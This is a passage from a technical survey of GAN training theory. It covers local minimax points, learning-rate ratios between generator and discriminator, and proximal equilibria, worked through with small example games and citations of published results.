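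In the Gaussian example, a bound on w makes the game non-realizable, but the generator still spreads its samples in the only direction there is. The discriminator's coefficient therefore stops at A = ½, and the outward push stops at 1, which a fast enough discriminator can overcome. Tightening the bound to |w| ≤ c moves the example towards missing rank:

| Bound c | Discriminator's A at the solution | Smallest τ that settles, very small steps | Upper limit on τη |
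|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.0025 |

The required ratio never exceeds 1, but the discriminator's learning rate has to shrink in proportion to c. At c = 0, which corresponds to a missing direction, no positive learning rate is small enough.

### When the discriminator responds fully

Fully optimising the discriminator does restore convergence for r = 1, provided that the generator takes the response into account. Feizi and colleagues solved for the best discriminator exactly and then trained the generator on the value that remained. For data with variances 4 and 1 and a generator (g₁, g₂), this value is

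V = ½(5 + g₁² + g₂²) − √(4g₁² + g₂²)

Its slope is zero at (2, 0) and at (0, 1), the best generators on the two axes. At (2, 0) the sideways curvature is 0.75, so a generator that tilts slightly away from this point returns to it. At (0, 1) the sideways curvature is −3, so a slight tilt grows until the generator reaches the first axis. Training therefore finds the minimax solution from almost every starting point. The paper's proof uses a distance formula that is exact only along the principal axes, but the correct formula leads to the same conclusion.

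This is consistent with the result that no number of discriminator steps is enough in alternating training, because the two procedures use different generator gradients. Alternating training computes the generator's gradient with the discriminator held fixed, however well trained it is, and a discriminator confined to the generator's current line gives no information about other lines. In the second procedure, the generator follows the gradient of the value after the discriminator responds, which includes how the discriminator would turn if the generator turned.

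Zhu and colleagues obtained the same effect by changing the networks. Their design forces the generator and the discriminator to share one direction v, so when the generator turns, the discriminator turns with it. The generator also chooses its variance b, and the discriminator chooses only a strength s:

V = ½[Tr(K) − s·vᵀKv + b − b/s]

The minimax value is the same as before, but the order in which the players choose no longer matters. They proved that alternating training, again with infinitely small steps, converges to the best direction unless it starts at right angles to that direction. This proves global convergence for a non-realizable GAN, since the generator's samples still lie on a line and the data do not.

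### Kernel discriminators

A linear generator can only stretch and rotate its noise. In a different simplification, the generator moves individual points and the discriminator is a smooth function built from a kernel. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (2022) analysed when such points are stable, and Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculated how fast they converge.

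The data consist of separate points, each with a fixed share of the total probability, or mass. The generator's points also have fixed masses, and only their positions change during training. The real points are far enough apart that each can be studied alone. The discriminator has a kernel width ℓ, roughly the distance over which its score can change, and a penalty of strength α on its overall size. Both networks update simultaneously.

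Suppose that one generated point of mass q sits on a real point of mass p. This is a fixed point of training even if p and q differ, in which case the generator does not match the data there. From the eigenvalues that Becker and colleagues derived, it is attracting exactly when τη < 2/α and

ηpq < αℓ² + q(p − q)/(τα)

If the real mass is larger than the generated mass, both terms on the right are positive, so small enough learning rates always work. A discriminator learning rate below 2/α and a generator learning rate below αℓ² are sufficient. A wider kernel or a stronger penalty raises the generator's limit.

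If the generated mass is larger, the discriminator gives the spot a low score, so the generator gains by moving the point away, much as in the Gaussian example. With small steps, training still settles if τ > q(q − p)/(α²ℓ²). For p = 0.4, q = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 at width ℓ = 1 and 0.8 at ℓ = 0.5. Halving α as well raises the threshold to 3.2. A discriminator with a narrow kernel and a weak penalty therefore has to learn faster to hold the point in place.

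When several generated points sit on the same real point and together have more weight than it does, the fixed point is unstable at every learning rate. Two of these generated points can move equal distances in opposite directions without changing their average position. To first order, this movement doesn't change the discriminator's gradient, so nothing counters the push that separates them.

This matters for non-realizable games because the real and generated masses each add up to 1. If every generated point sits on a real point and the masses do not match, at least one real point must have more generated mass than real mass. Whether the arrangement can settle then depends on whether the excess comes from one generated point or several.

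The kernel width ℓ also affects the path. When p and q are equal and the steps are small, training spirals inwards if ℓ is below 2p/(α√τ) and otherwise converges without oscillating. In simulations with one generated point close to its target and learning rates of 0.001, the measured speeds closely matched the predicted ones.

### Mismatched second moments

The models so far use exact gradients. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, instead analysed a GAN that learns from one real and one generated sample at a time. The data have signal in a few hidden directions and random noise in all n dimensions. The generator has to learn the directions, but its signal strength in each is fixed in advance, so it cannot match the data if those strengths are wrong.

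The discriminator scores a sample by its squared length along a few learned directions. As n grows, the overlaps between the three sets of directions follow a smooth, predictable path, which Bond and Doğan used to work out when the correct directions are stable. In their units, the discriminator's learning rate might be 0.5, the generator's 0.1 and the noise variance 1. If the generator's strengths are also correct, training starts to learn a direction only if its strength is above 0.5, and the solution is stable only if every strength is below 5.

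The correct directions can remain stable when the generator's strengths are wrong, as long as they aren't too far below the data's. At the same learning rates, a direction with data strength 0.8 is stable if the generator's strength there is above about 0.27 and unstable if it is lower. For a direction with data strength 1.8, the threshold is 1.

The stable point need not be a Nash equilibrium. At this point, the discriminator's directions line up with neither the data nor the generator. If the data has strength 0.8 along a direction and the generator has strength 0.5, a discriminator that turned towards that direction could raise V by 0.15. Sampling noise in the gradients helps keep training at the stable point because it erodes the discriminator's alignment at rate 0.25, while the mismatch between data and generator builds it up at rate 0.15.

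Stability also depends on how the generator's strengths align with its hidden directions. Bond and Doğan used data strengths of 0.8 and 1.8 and generator strengths of 0.5 and 2.1, then rotated the generator's strengths relative to those directions. The solution lost stability at about 33.7 degrees. The generator could undo this rotation by turning its weights, so the result rules out settling at that alignment but not in general.

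They also trained the model on handwritten digits for 120,000 steps. At the end, the discriminator was still closely aligned with the generator in several runs, and the ranking of the methods had changed during training. They do not claim that these runs had converged.

Whether the generator can match the data therefore does not determine whether training settles. The Wasserstein example cycles even though its generator can match the data, while generators with the wrong signal strengths or too much mass on a real point can settle. When a mismatch creates an outward push, settling depends on whether the discriminator's response, or noise in its updates, can counteract that push. When the generator's rank is too low, the push has no upper limit, so a faster discriminator is not enough.

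## Local minimax points and the speed of the discriminator

In the Gaussian example, training with small steps settles at the minimax solution once the learning-rate ratio τ exceeds about ½, although this solution is not a Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues defined the local minimax point to cover such cases. According to later theorems, training with a fast enough discriminator is drawn to these points and repelled from most others.

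### The definition

The minimax solution compares each generator with its best discriminator anywhere in the allowed class. Gradient steps only explore nearby parameters, so a local version is more relevant to training. Jin and colleagues call a pair (θ*, φ*) a local minimax point if there is a response radius h(δ), shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every small enough δ

V(θ*, φ) ≤ V(θ*, φ*) ≤ max V(θ, φ′)

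for all θ within δ of θ* and all φ within δ of φ*. The maximum runs over discriminators φ′ within h(δ) of φ*.

The left inequality means that the discriminator cannot increase V by changing slightly. The right one means that if the generator changes slightly, some nearby discriminator makes V at least as high as it was before. A local Nash equilibrium requires V to be at least as high even if the discriminator does not respond, so every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

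A local minimax point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. The game V = sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium, but every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point. A small change in x lowers V below 1, and an equal and opposite change in y restores it to 1.

When neither player is at a bound, both gradients vanish at a local minimax point, so it is a fixed point of training. Two conditions on the second derivatives are enough to show that a fixed point is local minimax:

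- V curves downwards in every direction of the discriminator's parameters, so the matrix V_φφ of second derivatives is negative definite.
- The matrix V_θθ − V_θφ V_φφ⁻¹ V_φθ is positive definite.

The second matrix is the generator's curvature once the discriminator adjusts to each move. Because V_φφ is negative definite, subtracting the term from V_θθ can raise the curvature but not lower it. A point that meets both conditions is a strict local minimax point. A strict local Nash equilibrium has the stronger requirement that V_θθ itself be positive definite.

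In game theory, the same order of play appears in the Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a move and a follower replies. The minimax solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, use the term "differential Stackelberg equilibrium" for what Jin and colleagues call a strict local minimax point.

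### Classifying games with two parameters

With one parameter per player, the behaviour near a fixed point at (0, 0) depends on three numbers in

V = ½αx² + cxy − ½βy²

where x minimises and y maximises. If y stays at 0, V is ½αx², and if x stays at 0, V is −½βy². The origin is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when α and β are both at least 0.

If β is positive, the best reply to x is y = cx/β, which gives V = ½(α + c²/β)x². The origin is then a strict local minimax point when α + c²/β is also positive. This can hold even if α is negative, provided the coupling c is strong enough.

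With very small steps, x moves at rate −(αx + cy) and y at rate τ(cx − βy). The origin attracts training when

α + τβ > 0 and αβ + c² > 0

The table applies these tests to several games.

| V | α, c, β | Nash equilibrium | Strict local minimax | Attracts, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² + xy − ½y² | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | at every τ |
| xy | 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | never, it cycles |
| Gaussian example, in u and b | −1, −2, 2 | no | yes | τ > ½ |
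| x² + 10xy + y² | 2, 10, −2 | no | no | τ < 1 |
| −x² + 2xy | −2, 2, 0 | no | no | never |

In the Gaussian example, V has curvature α = −1 in the generator's shift u. The discriminator's reply adds c²/β = 2, which brings the curvature to 1. With w held at its bound and a at its best value, the solution is a local minimax point of the whole game.

The learning-rate ratio τ appears only in α + τβ. If β is nonzero, a large enough τ gives this sum the same sign as β, whatever the value of α. A faster discriminator thus favours fixed points where it is at a local maximum and destabilises those where it is at a local minimum.

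### What happens as the discriminator speeds up

The same pattern holds for games with many parameters. Jin and colleagues proved that as τ goes to infinity, the attracting fixed points of simultaneous training with very small steps become exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate points where V_φφ is singular. When τ is large, the discriminator can move far while the generator hardly changes, so the generator in effect faces the best nearby discriminator.

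They also showed that no single finite ratio works for all games. For example, τ = 100 fails in two games with c = 1. When α = −1 and β = 0.005, the origin is a strict local minimax point but attracts only when τ is above 200. When α = 1 and β = −0.005, the origin is the worst nearby choice for the maximising player but attracts when τ is below 200.

Fiez and Ratliff fixed the game first and then looked for a ratio of learning rates. They considered fixed points where V_φφ and the generator's curvature after the discriminator's reply are both non-singular. They proved that such a point attracts training at every ratio above some finite threshold τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. They also proved that any other such point that attracts at equal learning rates repels training beyond some finite ratio.

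For a strict local minimax point in the two-parameter game, τ* is −α/β if α is negative and 0 otherwise. For larger games, Fiez and Ratliff find τ* exactly by computing the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives. Their method needs the location of the fixed point, which nobody knows in advance for an image GAN.

Raising τ far above the threshold can slow settling. At large τ the eigenvalues of the training dynamics split into two groups. One group grows in proportion to τ, which requires a smaller learning rate for the generator. The other approaches the curvatures that the generator faces after the discriminator's reply, which limits how fast training can settle. In the Gaussian example, the two eigenvalues are −1.12 and −17.9 at τ = 10, and the slower one tends to −1 as τ grows. Settling is fastest at τ of about 2.9, where the spiral disappears and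 disturbances decay at a rate of about 2.4.

The ratio also affects where training converges. Fiez and Ratliff built a polynomial game with a fixed point that was neither a Nash equilibrium nor local minimax. Training converged to it at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 5 and 12 it converged to a nearby Nash equilibrium. In another game, training from (−10, −2) with τ = 1 went to a Nash equilibrium at (10.57, −8.95). With every larger ratio they tried, it converged to a local minimax point much closer to the start, at (−11.03, −11.03).

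These theorems concern simultaneous steps, but at small enough learning rates they also cover alternating training.

### Ratios in image GANs

Fiez and Ratliff also analyzed GANs with the R1 or R2 gradient penalty, under the assumptions of Mescheder and colleagues, including that the generator matches the data. The solution is then a strict local minimax point, up to weight changes that leave the networks' outputs effectively the same, and it attracts nearby training at every learning-rate ratio. It is not a strict Nash equilibrium, because V is flat in the generator's parameters when the discriminator outputs zero. The theorem does not cover the non-realizable case, where the Gaussian example shows that a minimum ratio can be necessary.

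To test the effect of τ, they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. They kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and varied only the discriminator's. The table gives the mean FID of three runs after 300,000 updates, with an R1 penalty of strength 1 and an averaged generator.

| τ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
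| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

Quality improved up to a ratio of 4 and then declined, as we would expect from the speed limit in the small games. Similarly, training on the Dirac-GAN with a penalty of strength 0.3 converged faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16.

Fiez and Ratliff suggest that a higher ratio also damps oscillation, because averaging helped most at τ = 1. The evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, lengthening the average from about 100 steps to about 10,000 lowered the FID by 3.7 at τ = 1 and by 2.6 at τ = 8, but on CelebA the gain was slightly larger at τ = 8. The runs used the non-saturating loss and learning rates that decayed during training. Decay slows the weights whether or not they are near an attracting point, and FID does not show which kind of point they are near. The experiments support tuning the ratio, but they do not show that training ends at a local minimax point.

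### The claim of convergence to a local Nash equilibrium

The earlier paper *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017) reached a different conclusion about fast discriminators. It gave the two networks separate learning rates and argued that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. Its theorem allows the networks to have unrelated losses, so it also covers the non-saturating loss. The theorem requires both learning rates to shrink over time, the generator's faster, so that the ratio of the discriminator's rate to the generator's grows without bound.

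The theorem assumes that the discriminator converges to a local optimum λ(θ) for each fixed generator θ, and that the generator then converges to a minimum θ* given that discriminator. Under these assumptions, training reaches (θ*, λ(θ*)), which Heusel and colleagues identify as a local Nash equilibrium.

If the discriminator stays fixed while the generator converges, the assumption already makes (θ*, λ(θ*)) a local Nash equilibrium. The theorem then shows that training can reach a nearby Nash equilibrium if there is one, but gives no reason to expect one to exist. Fiez and Ratliff raise this objection, pointing out that the claim holds only for training that starts near a local Nash equilibrium, so the theorem assumes, rather than shows, which fixed points attract training.

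If the discriminator instead follows λ(θ) as the generator moves, as in a normal two-speed argument, the limit need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the Gaussian example, the discriminator's best reply to a shift u is b = −u. The generator then moves u at rate u + 2b = −u, so u = 0 is attracting and the assumption holds. With b fixed at 0, however, V curves downwards in u, so the generator gains by moving away from u = 0. The limit is therefore a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium.

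Heusel and colleagues' experiments showed better FID scores with separate learning rates, although they used constant rates and the theorem requires rates that shrink over training. The results are good evidence for using two rates, but not for a Nash equilibrium.

### A rival explanation: stability that depends on the opponent

Local minimax points require the discriminator to be at a local maximum. Schäfer and colleagues doubt that trained GANs meet even this requirement. They attribute the success of GANs to what they call implicit competitive regularization, in which training both networks together stabilizes points or regions that would not be stable if one network trained alone.

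Their example is V = x² + 10xy + y², where y maximises. If x is fixed at 0, V is y², so y = 0 is the worst choice for y. Trained alone with a learning rate of 0.01, y moves away from 0 by 2% per step. But simultaneous training, with a learning rate of 0.09 for x, converges to (0, 0). If y rises, x quickly becomes negative, and the term 10xy then pushes y back down.

Alternating training converges to the same point, and does so faster. One round is

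y′ = 0.1x + 1.02y

x′ = 0.82x − 0.9y′

The determinant is 0.82 × 1.02 = 0.836, and the eigenvalues are complex, so each round of alternating training multiplies the distance by about 0.915, compared with 0.963 for simultaneous steps. After 100 rounds, a disturbance has shrunk to about 0.01% of its original size under alternating training and about 2% under simultaneous training.

Convergence to a fixed point therefore does not prove that either player has made a sensible choice. The origin is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point, and training converges to it only because the maximising player is slow (τ = 1/9).

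Schäfer and colleagues think that something similar happens in real GANs. They support this by arguing that the divergence an optimal discriminator would compute cannot explain why the images look good, whether or not the discriminator is restricted. An unrestricted discriminator can give a high score to each training image and a low score everywhere else, so its optimum gives almost no information about which generator is better. Restricting the discriminator's slope avoids this but requires a measure of how similar two images are, and the usual choice, the distance between pixel values, matches human judgement poorly.

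They propose instead that the discriminator learns to detect visible flaws sooner than invisible ones. If the generator corrects each flaw as it is detected, the discriminator never has time to exploit the invisible ones. This hypothesis depends on the discriminator being only partly trained, whereas in the minimax account a fully trained discriminator is the ideal. The signs of memorisation in BigGAN's discriminators suggest that real discriminators can overfit in the way the dilemma describes.

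The two accounts overlap in the Gaussian example. The generator would leave u = 0 if it trained alone, and only the discriminator's response keeps it there. That point is a strict local minimax point and also fits the definition of implicit competitive regularization. The accounts disagree about whether the discriminator would also leave its position if the generator stopped training.

A defender of local minimax points can reply that the example needs an unusually slow discriminator. With small steps, the origin of x² + 10xy + y² stops attracting at τ = 1, where the two learning rates are equal, and GAN training commonly gives the discriminator an equal or higher learning rate, or extra steps. But with a generator learning rate of 0.09, alternating training converges to the origin until τ reaches about 1.22, so it still converges there at equal learning rates.

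The limit can also be much higher. If the last term is 0.01y² instead of y², the origin attracts until τ reaches about 100 with small steps. An image discriminator with millions of parameters may have many directions in which it could improve only slightly, so a ratio of 4 or 5 might not destabilise such a point. The theorem guarantees only that some finite ratio does when the second derivatives are non-singular.

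A defender of the local minimax explanation can give a better answer by pointing to gradient penalties. In the example, subtracting (γ/2)y² with γ above 2 makes V curve downwards in y, so the origin becomes a strict local minimax point. Many stable GANs use such penalties. Schäfer and colleagues would reply that a penalty on pixel-space slopes cannot explain image quality. They may be right, but a penalty could still explain why training settles, which is a separate question.

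Frozen-opponent tests can help separate the two accounts. At a local minimax point that is not a Nash equilibrium, the generator can improve alone but the discriminator cannot, at least by small changes. At a point like the origin of x² + 10xy + y², the discriminator can improve. It would also improve if the run were still drifting or cycling, so its improvement alone is not conclusive. At an exact fixed point the discriminator's gradient is zero, so with exact gradients the improvement should begin slowly. A steep improvement from the first step suggests that training had not reached a fixed point of either kind.

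### When the discriminator's curvature vanishes

The theorems on τ exclude points where V_φφ is singular, but such points are common in neural networks. In a network with ReLU units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so V is flat along that direction. This flatness is harmless because all points along it are equally good, but other flat directions cause more trouble.

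One example is V = ½x² + xy + y⁴. Here α = 1, c = 1 and β = 0, so with small steps the origin attracts training at every ratio, however large. Yet if x stays at 0, V is y⁴, so y = 0 is the maximising player's worst choice. The theorem of Jin and colleagues allows for degenerate points of this kind, so Schäfer and colleagues' account could still apply even when the discriminator is very fast.

Conversely, a non-strict local minimax point does not guarantee that training settles. In V = −x² + 2xy, the origin is a local minimax point because setting y = x/2 brings V back to 0 after any change in x. But α is −2 and β is 0, so the origin repels training at every ratio. The equilibrium of V = xy is also a non-strict local minimax point, and alternating training cycles around it.

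Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) posed the general question as an open problem in *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, giving the difficulty of GAN training as the motivation. A first-order method uses only values and gradients of V, not second derivatives.

*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2024) drops the assumption that V_φφ is non-singular. In its method, both players take a trial step, measure the gradients there, and then apply those gradients from where they started. With a large enough ratio, the method converges to points that satisfy the second-order conditions that local minimax points must meet.

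Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the method can still converge to a point that is not local minimax. For example, the origin satisfies them for ½x² + xy + y⁴ but is not a local minimax point.

Later work has concentrated on calm local minimax points, which are better behaved. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma et al., 2023) calls a local minimax point calm if the response radius h(δ) can be chosen to be at most a constant times δ. When the generator moves a small distance, the discriminator can then restore V by moving a comparable distance.

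All strict local minimax points are calm, and so are the origins of xy and −x² + 2xy. The origin of V = xy³ − x² is local minimax but not calm, because after the minimising player moves by x, the maximising player needs y to be at least about the cube root of x to restore V. A move of 0.001 therefore needs a reply of 0.1.

Some earlier work had already made this restriction implicitly. *Two-timescale EG* (Chae, 2023) assumes that the ratio h(δ)/δ is bounded when deriving one of the necessary conditions. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) studies games in which one player's choice limits the other's options, and shows that an existing set of optimality conditions for local minimax points are in fact conditions for calm ones.

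Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer to the open problem in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*. Their algorithm combines the damped gradient steps described earlier with direct comparisons of V. In each round it does the following:

1. It proposes new values of x and y from the gradients, with x moving more slowly than y.
2. It picks a random alternative to y within a fixed distance.
3. It switches to the alternative only if that raises V by more than a margin, which shrinks as the gradients do.

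The comparison can reveal an improvement in y that the gradient does not show. For example, the gradient of V = ½x² + xy + y⁴ is zero at the origin, but a random step in y raises V. If successive movements do not shrink fast enough, the algorithm restarts with smaller steps, and after enough failures it restarts from random positions.

Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that the algorithm converges to any calm local minimax point where the full matrix of second derivatives, over both players' parameters, is invertible, if it starts close enough. If this matrix is invertible at every fixed point and at least one calm local minimax point exists, the algorithm almost surely converges to a calm local minimax point from any starting point that is not a fixed point.

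On a game similar to ½x² + xy + y⁴, two extragradient methods approached the wrong point in 30 runs of 300,000 steps, while the new algorithm went to a true solution. Without its comparisons, the new algorithm also approached the wrong point.

This is evidence about what an algorithm can find, not about what ordinary alternating training does, because GAN training makes no such comparisons. The proof also requires exact gradients and values of V, whereas real training estimates them from random batches. Rescaling weights also creates flat directions that make the full matrix singular, so the theorems do not cover typical image GANs. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave degenerate points, points that are not calm, and noisy gradients for future work.

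### Games where no local minimax point is within reach

Every smooth game on closed, bounded sets has a minimax solution, but Jin and colleagues proved that some of these games have no local minimax point. They also showed that a minimax solution need not be a local minimax point, or even a fixed point.

Their example is V = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. When x is 0, V reaches its maximum of 1 at y = π and y = −π. For any other x, one of these two values of y makes 0.2xy positive, so the maximum of V over y is above 1. The minimax solutions are therefore (0, π) and (0, −π).

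At (0, π), however, the slope of V in x is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so gradient descent immediately lowers x. To counter this, the discriminator would have to jump from y = π to y = −π, which it cannot do in small steps. The only interior fixed point is (0, 0), where y is the worst choice for the discriminator. A discriminator that follows local gradients can therefore fail to enforce the minimax solution, however fast it is.

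Jin and colleagues show that the minimax solution is also a local minimax point if, for each fixed generator, every local maximum in the discriminator's parameters is also a global maximum and V is strongly concave near it. The Gaussian example with a quadratic discriminator satisfies this condition near its solution, because V is concave in a and b. No comparable result is known for image discriminators.

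The quadratic GAN with too few noise inputs fails differently. It has no fixed point where the discriminator's matrix A is invertible, and so no local minimax point with A invertible. The minimax generator exists, but the corresponding discriminator lies on the boundary of the allowed set.

Training may never reach a strict local minimax point, even if the game has one and the ratio is high enough to make it attracting. Fiez and Ratliff note that their results do not rule out cycles, and Hu and Simchi-Levi cite earlier work showing that training can be drawn to cycles and to other sets that contain no fixed point. The theorems determine which points training can stay at once it gets there, but they give no general reason to expect it to get there.

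Stronger guarantees require a simpler discriminator. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, proved that training with a suitable ratio of learning rates almost surely converges to a set of strict local minimax points. The generator's problem may be non-convex, but the discriminator's must be strongly concave or satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The latter condition makes the squared gradient at least proportional to the remaining gap to the best value, so the discriminator cannot get stuck at a poor fixed point. The discriminators that memorised ImageNet or collapsed late in training have no such guarantee, so a long stretch of stable samples in those runs could reflect a local minimax point, a slow cycle or a point that is stable only against a slow opponent.

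## Proximal equilibrium and limited discriminator response

At a local minimax point, the discriminator may respond to the generator anywhere within a small distance, without penalty. At Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium, it may move any distance, but the distance is penalized. They proposed this concept for games like the Gaussian example, where the generator can always improve its objective if the discriminator is held fixed.

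### The definition

Suppose the discriminator may replace D with another discriminator D′, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance between them. The proximal objective is the best value of V it can reach after paying:

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²]

The number λ sets the price, and ‖·‖ is some way of measuring the distance between two discriminators. A pair (G*, D*) is a λ-proximal equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with V_λ in place of V. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that this is the same as requiring, for every allowed G and D,

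V(G*, D) ≤ V(G*, D*) ≤ max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D*‖²]

The left inequality means that D* is a best response to G*. The right one means that if the generator changes, the discriminator can respond so that V, minus the penalty for moving away from D*, is at least the old value of V.

In the payoff table from the introduction, the minimax solution is (G1, D2), with V = 2. If the generator switches to G2, V drops to 1 against D2, but the discriminator can raise it to 3 by switching to D1. If D1 and D2 are a distance 1 apart, the payoff after subtracting the proximal penalty is 3 − λ/2, which is at least 2 when λ is at most 2. So (G1, D2) is a λ-proximal equilibrium for every λ up to 2, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

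Removing the penalty can only increase the right-hand side of the inequality, so V(G*, D*) is no greater than the value any other generator gets against its own best discriminator. Every proximal equilibrium is therefore a global minimax solution, which is a much stronger requirement than local minimax. The poor solutions at which some of Feizi and colleagues' GANs settled cannot be proximal equilibria. Farnia and Ozdaglar use the term "local proximal equilibrium" when they discuss trained networks, but they do not define it.

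### From minimax to Nash

A higher λ penalizes the discriminator's replies more heavily, so fewer generator-discriminator pairs qualify as equilibria. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the set of equilibria for a larger λ lies inside the set for a smaller one. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the set contains all the minimax solutions. As λ goes to infinity, the discriminator can no longer move, so only the Nash equilibria remain.

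A game with a minimax solution need not have a proximal equilibrium for any positive λ. In the game V = 0.2xy − cos y from the previous section, the minimax solutions are (0, π) and (0, −π), both with V = 1. Suppose play is at (0, π) and x becomes slightly negative. A reply near y = π leaves V slightly below 1. A jump to y = −π would raise V slightly above 1, but it incurs a penalty of (λ/2)(2π)², or about 20λ, however small the change in x. For any positive λ, a small enough change in x therefore benefits the minimising player. Gradient steps also leave (0, π) immediately, so the notion agrees with the dynamics in this game.

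*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) uses the proximal objective to measure training progress. It describes the proximal equilibrium as guaranteed to exist, but for positive λ, Farnia and Ozdaglar proved existence only for Wasserstein GANs under further assumptions.

### When the generator's gradient is available

Training on V_λ requires its gradient in the generator's parameters θ. Farnia and Ozdaglar give conditions under which this is simple to compute. Let φ be the discriminator's parameters. Suppose that the squared distance from D_φ to any fixed discriminator curves upwards in φ by at least m in every direction, and that the gradient of V in φ changes by at most M per unit of φ. If M is below λm/2, then the discriminator's problem is strongly concave and has a single best reply φ*. The gradient of V_λ in θ is then the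 ordinary gradient of V in θ, evaluated at φ*:

∇θ V_λ(θ, φ) = ∇θ V(θ, φ*)

The generator does not need to differentiate through the discriminator's reply, because a small change in φ* has no first-order effect on the maximum.

*Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* points out that the conditions create a trade-off. A larger λ makes the discriminator's reply easier to compute, but if λ is too large, there may be no equilibrium.

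The first condition rarely holds for neural networks. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged, so the distance is zero along that direction and m cannot be positive. In practice, the discriminator takes a fixed number of optimiser steps and reaches only an approximate best reply. The Gaussian example does not have this difficulty, because V is concave in the discriminator's coefficients a and b, and the reply is unique for every positive λ.

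### Wasserstein GANs

Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between discriminators by their slopes at the data. Their Sobolev norm is

‖D‖² = E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

with the average taken over real samples x. For the quadratic discriminator D(x) = ½ax² + bx and N(0, 4) data, it is 4a² + b².

The W2GAN result uses the cost (k/2)‖x − x′‖² and considers the best discriminator for each allowed generator. If these discriminators form a convex set, the generator closest to the data and its best discriminator are a (1/k)-proximal equilibrium. The published version states the same result with 1/(4k) because it omits the factor ½ from the cost and the penalty.

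The proof is mostly geometry. Once the discriminator has replied, V equals ‖D‖²/(2k), where D is the best discriminator for the current generator. Choosing a generator is therefore like choosing a point in a convex set, and the best choice, D*, is the point closest to the origin. Any point in the set at distance d from D* has a squared length at least d² greater than that of D*. If the generator moves to such a point and the discriminator replies in full, V rises by at least d²/(2k), which equals the proximal penalty on the reply when λ = 1/k.

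In the Gaussian example, k is 1 and the best discriminator has a = 1 − |w|/2 and b = −u. As w and u vary, a ranges from ½ to 1 and b takes every value. The points (a, b) form a convex strip, so the theorem applies. The minimax solution w = 1, u = 0, a = ½, b = 0 is a 1-proximal equilibrium, even though the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The largest λ for which this works is higher. Suppose the generator shifts its mean by u while w stays at 1. With a held at ½, the discriminator's best paid reply is b = −2u/(2 + λ), and the proximal objective becomes

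V_λ = ½ + ½(1 − 2λ/(2 + λ))u²

The curvature in u is 1 when the discriminator's replies are unrestricted (λ = 0), ⅓ at λ = 1, 0 at λ = 2 and −1 in the limit of infinite λ. The generator therefore gains nothing by shifting its samples while λ is at most 2. It also gains nothing by narrowing them, because with a = ½ the first term becomes 1 − w²/2, which is lowest at |w| = 1. So the condition holds against every allowed generator when λ is at most 2. It fails above 2 because a small shift then lowers V_λ at order u², and changes in a affect V_λ only at order u⁴, too little to offset this.

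The theorem gives only half of this range because its proof assumes a full reply. At λ = 1, the full reply b = −u raises V by ½u² but incurs a proximal penalty of ½u², so the discriminator has no net gain. The smaller reply b = −2u/3 gives it a net gain of u²/6.

The convexity assumption requires the average of two best discriminators to be the best discriminator for some third generator. In two dimensions, generators with one noise input violate it. Averaging the best discriminators for samples on two different lines gives the best discriminator for samples that spread in both directions, and no generator with one noise input can produce such samples.

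The result for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN needs stronger assumptions. Let α²(x) be the distance that the data point x travels when optimal transport turns the data into the generator's distribution. The functions α(x)∇D(x), one for each generator, must form a convex set, and α²(x) must be at least λ/2, for some λ > 0, for every data point and every allowed generator. Under these conditions, the closest generator and its best discriminator form a λ-proximal equilibrium.

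The condition on α² fails in the Gaussian example. Against w = 1 and u = 0, the best discriminator with slope at most 1 is |x|. Each data point then moves towards 0 without crossing it, so a point at x = 0.01 moves by at most 0.01, and no positive λ satisfies the condition. More generally, the condition fails for any class containing a generator that reproduces even a small part of the data almost exactly, so the theorem is less useful for stronger generators.

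Another limitation of the norm is that it compares slopes only at real samples. When the data are a finite set of training images, the discriminator can therefore change without penalty away from those images, where most generated images lie. Even an infinite λ then leaves the discriminator some room to respond, so the resulting proximal equilibria need not be Nash equilibria. With normally distributed data this problem disappears, because the discriminator can only add a constant without penalty, and a constant cancels out of a Wasserstein objective.

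### Proximal equilibria that training does not settle at

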